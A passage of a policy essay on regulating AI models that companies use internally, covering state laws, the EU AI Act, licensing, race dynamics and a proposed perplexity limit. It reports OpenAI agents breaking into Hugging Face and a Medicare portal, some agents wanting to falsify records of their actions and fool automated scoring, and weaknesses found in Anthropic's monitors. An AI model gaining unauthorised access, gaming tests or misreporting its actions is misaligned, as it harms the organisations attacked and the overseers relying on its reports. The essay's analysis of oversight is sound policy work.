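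Even a protected whistleblower knows only part of what happens inside a company and may misunderstand it. Tight limits on access to a model also reduce the number of people who could report problems with it. People who speak out after resigning, as David Robinson did after leaving OpenAI, can explain how the company makes decisions, but they no longer see its new models.

### How long outsiders waited

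| Event | When outsiders learned | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest known test breach, in April | Anthropic disclosed it at the end of July | 13 to 17 weeks |
| Unauthorised access to Medicare's portal, 18 June | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September | 12 weeks |
| The attack on Hugging Face, which ended on 13 July | The independent investigators published on 26 August | About 6 weeks |
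| Anthropic's models of 15 July possibly crossing a warning threshold | METR published its judgement on 5 November | 16 weeks |

The test results were public as soon as the model posted them on GitHub, but a stranger who found them would have had no reason to know that an unreleased model had disobeyed an instruction.

These delays have different causes. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in August, 44 to 74 days after it happened, and took another 10 to 40 days to tell the Australian government. A reporting deadline or a whistleblower could have shortened only the second period. Anthropic did not know about its own breaches until it searched its records in July. To shorten a delay like that, a company needs better monitoring or an outsider with permission to search the logs.

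The last delay in the table arose because a careful review takes time. By the time METR published its judgement on the July models, Anthropic had finished training at least two more. An outside judgement that takes 16 weeks can improve the next risk report, but it comes too late to affect how staff use the model it covers.

### Secrets, security and goodwill

Companies have reason to withhold some information. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing exactly what was speeding up the company's research would be commercially damaging and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If competition makes AI more dangerous, publishing those details could also increase the danger. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

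Kolt and colleagues propose giving governments details of training, and giving other developers and independent experts only information about risks and safeguards. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any. They acknowledge that this division is hard to apply, because an alignment technique can be both a training detail and a safeguard. This division would still have helped with METR's review of Anthropic, since a government body able to keep the unredacted version secret could have checked the reasoning without informing Anthropic's rivals.

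Outsiders can also create a security risk, because each person given access is another target for thieves. But most reviews do not require a copy of the weights. The investigators at OpenAI worked on its premises, could not run the main model involved in the attack, and had to ask for data instead of retrieving it themselves. Outside access can improve security too, as it did when METR's researcher found the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitors.

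The objection that evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate is harder to answer. METR does not accept payment for this work, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits in six days at OpenAI. More importantly, it needs companies to invite it back. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

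METR has published findings its hosts might not have liked, including its criticism of Anthropic's February report and its doubts about the July models. Goodwill may have more effect on which questions an evaluator gets to ask than on what it publishes. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, one reader blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and called for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. The reader wanted legislators to consider requiring such access for serious incidents if companies would not offer it.

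The board can demand evidence without an airline's consent and publishes its own findings. Airlines and manufacturers help establish the facts, because they know the aircraft best, but they do not take part in the analysis. The board can only recommend changes, and a separate regulator decides whether to impose them. AI companies could adopt part of this arrangement by agreeing now to let investigators choose the questions after the next incident.

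## Laws that apply before a model is released

METR and the other outside reviewers had inside access to OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies agreed to it. A legislature can require companies to report on their models. California has had such a law in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. A hypothetical example shows how much these laws require of a company whose model no customer ever uses.

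### An invented model

Suppose a Californian company with revenue of $20 billion a year trains a model with 1 trillion active parameters, the weights the model uses for any one piece of text. It uses 20 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to correct the weights afterwards:

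6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶

Training ends in December 2026. From January to June 2027, staff in San Francisco, New York, Chicago and Dublin use the model to write code and run experiments. The company then replaces the model without ever having sold it.

All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so this model exceeds the threshold by 20 per cent. The count includes RL and other later training. If the company had used only 16 trillion tokens, pre-training would have used 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and RL that added a little over 4 per cent would have brought the model into scope. Computing power is a convenient legal test because a company can estimate it before training starts, but it is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do.

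The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, treats a company as a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold. But it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with that much computing power. If that definition is read literally, a checkpoint from the first five-sixths of this run is not yet a frontier model, and the company might not have to report an accident involving it.

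Most of the duties fall only on a "large" frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The invented company qualifies because of its other products. A start-up with billions from investors but no sales would not qualify, even if it trained the same model. It would still have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not have to send California regular reports on internal use.

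### What the company owes three states

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The law requires the company to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets round its oversight.

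Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report on the model until it makes the model available to a third party, and lending it to an outside evaluator doesn't count.

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies most of California's definitions and duties. It adds a requirement that large developers file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's names, addresses,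 main owners and contacts, but not its models. Each large developer also pays a share of the cost of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers need that office's approval to report on any schedule other than quarterly, and the office can write rules that require further reports.

Illinois followed on 6 July and became the first state to require independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the invented company has to file a disclosure statement from January 2027 and send summaries about internal use. The framework and annual audits become compulsory only in January 2028, six months after the company retires its model.

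The auditors will see unredacted documents, though a company may forbid them to take notes or copies away. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But as Transformer points out, the auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is any good.

None of the three states sets a minimum standard for the plan either. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The state's attorney general can still sue a company that breaks its own framework, which makes previously voluntary promises enforceable but also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can also withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause, if it publishes the new framework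 and a justification within 30 days.

### What it may owe the European Union

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The invented model's training took 12 times as many. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it would, so the notice could be due before training ended. The developer would also have to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out how companies that sign it can meet these duties.

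It is unclear whether any of this applies to a model that is never sold. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) note that the Act applies to AI *systems* that a company puts into service in the EU, including "for own use", but mentions general-purpose *models* only when a company places them on the market. They argue from recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, that a company that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. The invented company did this when it gave its model tools and let staff in Dublin use it.

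The same recital exempts a model used purely for internal processes if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This last sentence supports Kwon and Casper's reading, but a recital only guides the interpretation of the articles, and the question remains untested.

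The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption would not cover a model used to speed up commercial AI development. That seems right, since the research serves a product.

It is also unclear what European officials would receive for an internal model. Kwon and Casper say officials would mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, because the Code requires a detailed report only when a company places a model on the market. But if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, as Kwon and Casper argue elsewhere, the company should have to submit the detailed report too.

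| Law | What the company owes for this model | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A published framework and two confidential summaries | 15 days after discovering it | $1 million per violation |
| New York | The same, plus a disclosure statement | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
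| Illinois | A disclosure statement and two summaries in 2027; a framework and an audit from 2028 | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| European Union | Notice to the Commission, a risk assessment and safeguards, if the Act covers internal use | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

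If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the company to tell the police or another suitable authority. The figures for the Illinois fines come from a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft.

A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so a single state fine would hardly affect it. New York's specific penalty for not filing a disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, or $181,000 for the six months in the example, plus the unpaid fees. The maximum European fine would be $600 million, enough to influence a board's decision, but the company could first dispute whether the Act covers the model.

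### No federal statute yet

Congress had not passed a federal frontier AI law by early December 2026, so the company has no obligations under one. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2 December 2026) described the states as acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". The federal government's main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

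The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline under which state laws that are more protective would survive, but did not release the full text.

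Technology companies want a single national standard because, they argue, differing state rules are costly to follow. This argument is weak in the invented case because the three states share almost the same definitions, and a company can satisfy all of them by using the shortest deadline everywhere. The invented company would send six summaries and two disclosure statements in six months, a small burden for a business of its size.

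Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects them to press for rules on frontier models. The firm considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because the president is a Republican. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may act faster than Congress.

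### Three gaps, and what has changed

Kwon and Casper compared the European rules with the laws of California and New York and with a 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps that could leave an internal model without oversight. They wrote in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law.

The first gap is unclear scope. California and New York both require a framework to explain how the company reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A company could call months of heavy use an experiment rather than extensive use. In both laws, however, the word appears in only one item of the framework, so Kwon and Casper overstate this problem when they describe extensive use as the trigger for regulation. The regular summaries cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, extensive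 or not. The revenue test is a bigger gap, because it exempts a company that sells nothing from the summaries.

The second gap is that companies assess their models at fixed times while the models keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January and then retrains it every day in February. By March the system may be able to do much more, although no single change looked important enough to disclose. Staff may also have made several versions of it for different jobs. The EU's Code requires a new assessment when a model's abilities or tools change materially, but the company decides what is material.

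California's law calls for quarterly summaries but lets companies propose a different schedule. Even with a report every three months, a model could improve a great deal between reports. A legislature could narrow this gap by requiring a new summary whenever a company gives an internal model a specified permission, such as the ability to change training code. An inspector could check the company's records to see whether it had granted that permission, whereas what counts as "material" is always open to argument.

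The last gap is that regulators cannot see what exists inside a company. Kwon and Casper note that an official has to know a company is covered before demanding its documents, but the evidence for that may be in those documents. The 2025 federal bill would have let officials request code, data and even weights, but its main sanction was a ban on releasing the model, which would do little to deter a company that never intends to release it.

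New York's disclosure statements help officials know which companies to ask, and Illinois has since adopted them too. Neither state's list would have shown that Anthropic had finished three unreleased models in the summer and autumn of 2026. Kwon and Casper also found that no independent party checks whether the summaries are true. The biggest improvement since their paper is that Illinois auditors will do some of this checking from 2028.

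Employees can also fill some of the gap. SB 53 forbids a company from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while doing other work has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

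### Would the July break-in have been reportable?

The three states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, steals them or alters them without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, which means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.
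- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind could apply. Mackenzie Arnold, a policy lawyer quoted in Transformer, concluded that the attack "(seemingly) wouldn't qualify" in any of the three states.

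Arnold wrote this in the days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The independent investigators' report in August somewhat strengthened the case for reporting the attack, because it found that some agents had wanted to falsify the records of their own actions. The exception for tests also might not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception.

On the other hand, the agents seem to have meant to fool only the automated scoring. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that this scoring was neither a control nor a form of monitoring, and that cheating on a test does not show a greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold's conclusion is still the more likely one, but it is less certain than it was in July.

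The EU's Code has a lower threshold for reporting. Kwon and Casper note that signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, even if they never release it. The July attack would probably qualify if the model was within the Act's scope.

A duty to report would not have made the attack public any sooner, because OpenAI announced on 21 July, two days after the alert, that its models were responsible. The Medicare breach is a better argument for a deadline, because OpenAI did not tell the Australian government promptly after discovering it. But the state laws would not have helped Australia much. Reports go to state offices, which may pass them on to other public bodies, and the laws do not require the company to tell the victim.

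The definition also leaves out theft of weights until somebody is hurt. A report before anyone is hurt would be especially valuable, because officials might still be able to warn likely targets. A better definition would include any theft of weights and any unauthorised access by a model to another organisation's systems. That definition would produce many more reports, since by early October OpenAI alone had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. An office with a few specialists could handle that many, especially if the first report were a short form.

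### Permission before training

Existing American laws mostly require companies to provide information. In California and New York, an official who read an alarming summary from the invented company could not order the company to stop using the model. Several proposals would give the government that kind of power.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues proposed safety standards for frontier models, and registration and reporting so that governments could see what companies were building. To make companies comply, they considered giving supervisory bodies enforcement powers and requiring a licence to release a frontier model, or perhaps to develop one.

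If the law required a licence to develop, the invented company would have had to apply for one in 2026, before it started the run. Other industries offer precedents for oversight that starts while the risks are least understood. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies submit their plans for clinical trials before the trials begin.

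The agency would have no model to test when deciding whether to license a training run. It could examine forecasts from scaling laws and results from smaller models, but forecasts of ability are unreliable. It would learn more by examining the company's security, test environments, past incidents and willingness to stop a run. The decision would therefore depend largely on whether the company was competent and trustworthy.

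In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company itself. A company would be covered because of what it is and does, such as spending a very large amount on AI research and development. Regulators would then examine how it manages risk across all its work, much as bank supervisors examine a bank's controls and reserves rather than approving each loan.

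This approach suits internal deployment well. It would cover the company before it trained the hypothetical model and while it used the model, however often staff modified it. It would also cover the start-up with no revenue, because training the model costs a great deal of money. The state laws already take this approach in part, since they require a framework from the company rather than a separate approval for each model, but they apply only to companies that train a model above the compute threshold.

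Regulating the company also has a weakness, because good procedures don't guarantee a safe model, and a supervisor who examines procedures may never look closely at the model that causes the trouble. Ball has since joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures. Transformer quotes him as saying that part of the solution to problems with internal models is "careful measurement and monitoring". A supervisor of companies would need to check this model by model.

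In November 2026, Dario Amodei called for regulation that again focused on the model. According to KTVU, he wants the law to allow "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. He also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. An agency could then let the invented company's run begin, test a checkpoint in the autumn, and halt the run if it had crossed a threshold. That agency would have more evidence than one that had to decide before training.

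The quoted wording does not mention internal use. All three states define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. If a federal law borrowed that definition, a power to block deployment would not apply to the hypothetical model during its six months inside the company, unless the law also covered internal use explicitly. Amodei's proposed waiting period would delay the model's use in capabilities research by 60 to 90 days, but it would not let an agency stop the company from using a dangerous model for other purposes.

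### Objections to giving a regulator more power

Regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the industry it regulates, is a serious risk in this field because most people who understand frontier models work, or used to work, for the companies that build them. Established companies may also welcome a licence that newcomers cannot afford. Companies already influence the law. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the reports on internal use public, but Transformer reports that the requirement was dropped during negotiations after fierce opposition from companies.

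A legislature can reduce the danger of regulatory capture by exempting small developers, as the state laws do, requiring the agency to publish its reasons, and stopping officials from taking jobs at companies they have just regulated. At present, companies usually decide for themselves whether their models are safe enough to train and use, so a captured regulator might do no worse. But it could still do harm by giving the public false confidence, as the Nimrod's safety case did.

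The states' lack of staff and expertise may be the more immediate problem. California has a single AI Science Advisor to review the reports on internal use, according to Transformer. One person can read a few summaries but cannot check a claim about containment or decide whether a training run should stop. Funding is the easier part to fix. New York will charge large developers to fund its office once its law takes effect in January 2027, and a federal agency could pay for specialists the same way.

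METR's review of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and an agency that took as long over each model would soon have a queue. A legislature would have to set a deadline and decide what happens when the agency misses it. If the company may then go ahead, a weak agency will approve dangerous models by default, but if the company must wait, the same agency will stop safe ones. A sensible compromise is to let most runs proceed automatically when the deadline passes and hold back only those whose early tests suggest a severe danger.

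The remaining objection is that officials would refuse permission arbitrarily, because nobody knows exactly what level of capability is dangerous. Even a careful agency would often be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that it examines 20 training runs, one of which is dangerous. It has an 80 per cent chance of blocking the dangerous run and a 10 per cent chance of blocking each safe one. On average it blocks 0.8 dangerous runs and 1.9 safe ones, so about 70 per cent of the runs it blocks are safe.

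Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake does. If blocking a safe run means a delay of a few weeks while the company supplies more evidence, many mistakes are worth accepting to prevent one catastrophe. If it means cancelling a project that has already cost billions, companies will fight every order, and officials may become too cautious to issue one. Limiting the agency to short halts, which expire unless it renews them with new reasons, would help.

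An official might also refuse permission for political reasons, such as punishing a company whose chief executive has criticised the government. Published thresholds and quick court appeals would reduce this danger but not remove it, because judges tend to defer to experts on technical questions. Vaguer thresholds are easier for officials to abuse. OpenAI took weeks to decide whether Astra met a threshold the company had written itself, so a law giving officials the power to block training would need thresholds that an outsider could apply faster and with less room for argument.

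## Agreements among competitors to slow development

A law that lets officials halt a training run could take years to pass. Dario Amodei wants AI companies to agree on common standards in the meantime because "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly" (*Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express).

A company can also slow down alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic did at times in 2026, but its rivals may carry on. Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and their leads over one another are even shorter. If a careful company pauses for longer than its lead, a less careful rival may overtake it. The pause then delays the next dangerous model by no more than that lead, and the careful company has less influence over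 the model's development.

A company that slows down alone can still help if rivals copy its example, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Amodei says those companies then usually become more interested in the practice.

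Rivals have quickly copied some measures that require little sacrifice. Altman promised embedded evaluators at OpenAI soon after Amodei had promised them at Anthropic. Slowing down requires a greater sacrifice, and there is less sign of rivals copying it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September essay, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic itself said in its share prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

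### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, analysed this problem mathematically. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, under these assumptions:

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race. When it is small, cutting corners does.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions cost speed.
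- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

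Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by choosing less than *s* − Δ, which is then also the most its chance of success can be. If it lets the leader win, the outcome is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it on average. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

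The highest safety level the leader can choose without risking its lead is Δ/*e*, where Δ is the size of the lead and *e* is the enmity between competitors. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity (*e* = 1), its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

The same example shows why slowing down can fail if only one team does it. At maximum enmity, the second team takes no precautions and stays just behind the leader. If the leader raises its own safety to 0.3, the second team wins and disaster is certain. If both teams raise their safety by 0.5, the leader stays in front and the chance of disaster falls to 30 per cent. But the second team could then win by secretly cutting its safety to just below 0.5, so each team needs a way to check on the other.

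### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know less. If no team knows even its own capability, each of the *n* teams has the same chance of winning, 1/*n*. Cutting safety by a small amount improves that chance by the amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth *se*. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

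*s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that is more than 1

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take more risks. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
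| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, the danger is never greater when teams know less about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that cannot tell whether it is weak, or whether a rival is close behind, has less reason to take risks. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

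The percentages should not be taken as forecasts. The model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release a series of systems and can change course after an accident. It also assumes that precautions always slow development, but RLHF did not. Still, it explains how companies could make a disaster likely even if they all fear one.

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on its progress and urged rivals to do the same. AI companies already know their own capabilities and can test one another's released products, so the realistic comparison is between the last two columns of the table. In that comparison, the effect of publishing depends on both enmity and μ. When μ is 1, publishing doesn't change the danger between bitter enemies and reduces it between milder rivals. When μ is 2, publishing increases the danger between bitter enemies. Nobody has measured enmity or μ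 for AI companies.

Publishing can also make an agreement possible, a benefit the calculations leave out. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust. If companies publish their progress without agreeing on a limit, they may learn only how close the race is. To reduce this risk, each company could give its figures to an outside evaluator, who would tell the others only whether that company was within an agreed limit.

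### Pachocki's proposed limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested what companies could measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which he published on 22 November. He proposed limits based on log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next token:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Each *p* is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, its log-perplexity is (0.11 + 0.69 + 1.61) / 3, about 0.80. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718. Here it is about 2.2, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

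OpenAI takes this measurement after pre-training, using part of its own internal code that it keeps out of the training data.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
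| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further major abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki argues that pre-training creates most of a model's underlying ability, and that later methods such as reinforcement learning mostly draw it out. Benchmarks go out of date as models master them, but developers have been able to use perplexity for years. He admits that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity score.

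Pachocki is especially worried about what happens when models start to improve pre-training. For more than a year, OpenAI's researchers had been testing their models on open mathematics problems. Once they upgraded to a model at about 0.76, it began to produce groundbreaking results one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pre-training research as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring would probably not keep up. His evidence is indirect, and he notes that research on training depends more on experiments than mathematics does. He also attributes most of OpenAI's sharp gains in 2026 to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to AI, though AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

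Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. They would then agree on the next limit. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, because he expects these monitors to become less reliable and models to become better at recognising tests. He also wants common rules for evaluating models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and wants developers to try to find faults in the safety cases for these models by the time anyone first uses them.

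OpenAI's chief scientist has not proposed 0.70 as the limit itself. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it.

### What perplexity misses

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of perplexity scores. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. A score does not correspond to any task that people care about. Some advances, above all step-by-step reasoning, make a model far more capable without reducing its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model.

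The last problem makes it hard to interpret a small improvement. If the lowest possible score is 0.60, a model that goes from 0.76 to 0.68 has halved its avoidable error, from 0.16 to 0.08. If the lowest possible score is 0.30, the same improvement removes only about a sixth of the avoidable error. Near the lowest possible score, a slight fall in perplexity could therefore mean a large jump in ability.

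A more serious problem is that a limit based on perplexity alone would miss the gains from reasoning. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI made nearly all its progress in between through reasoning and other training after pre-training, and the limit would have allowed almost all of it. A company that reached the limit could also keep improving the same base model with RL, so the "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal would have to cover the finished model.

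In the only direct comparison so far, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The scores are comparable because Microsoft had access to the data and uses the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

Suleyman suggested that companies with different tokenizers might have to report bits per byte instead, which divides the total error by the length of the text in bytes. Suppose two models both have a total error of 20 nats on a 100-byte text, but one splits it into 25 tokens and the other into 20. Their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0, but both score about 0.29 bits per byte because they predict the text equally well.

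Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures without access to its internal code. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve results from how the company measured it. An independent organisation could partly address these problems by writing a new test text, keeping it secret, and running every developer's base model on it, though it would still need to know that each model existed.

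Even so, perplexity has an advantage over the computing power threshold in American state laws. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus noted, in a personal capacity, that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A company that learns to train the same model with half the computing power might drop below a legal threshold, but the model's perplexity would not change.

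METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits and urged other companies to publish their perplexity scores. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure of capability, according to Diario TI. Anthropic has not published its own, and Mowshowitz thinks securities law may be one reason. The company is in a quiet period until 14 December after its stock market listing, and it could face legal claims over a figure it had left out of its prospectus.

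### What companies and governments have offered each other

Three proposals from the autumn of 2026 would limit AI progress, but the White House accord, the only text that several companies have signed, would not.

| Attempt | What it would limit | Who would verify it | What would happen after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September essay | The rate of unchecked AI progress | Outside evaluators inside each company | Evaluators would report incidents, and regulation would cover companies that refused to cooperate |
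| White House accord, 29 September | Nothing, but companies promise four layers of oversight | An outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the company's board | No legal penalty |
| Pachocki's proposal, 22 November | Log-perplexity, alongside other measurements | Not specified | Not specified |
| Altman and Brockman's statement, 30 November | How far AI may surpass people | Not specified | Not specified |
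| US–China dialogue | No limit when the United States announced it | Not specified | Not specified |

In his September essay, Amodei wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast they advance. Embedded evaluators would check compliance, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. This was the most complete of the proposals for voluntary coordination because it identified who would check compliance. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed it but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about harm that occurs before release.

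Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House accord with President Trump. Hindustan Times reported that Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. The companies promise to monitor their models during training and deployment, keep them from hacking systems unintentionally, and have an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check their controls. A board committee is supposed to make sure the companies fix any problems.

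Trump called the accord "morally binding". It does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could comply while checking very different things. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as an invitation to "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

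The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, which governments might later write into law. These meetings could become the most useful part of the accord. Altman has suggested using them to discuss perplexity, and the companies could also agree on a common test text and on who would run the test. But standards for auditing each company's safeguards would not slow development unless they included a point at which it had to stop.

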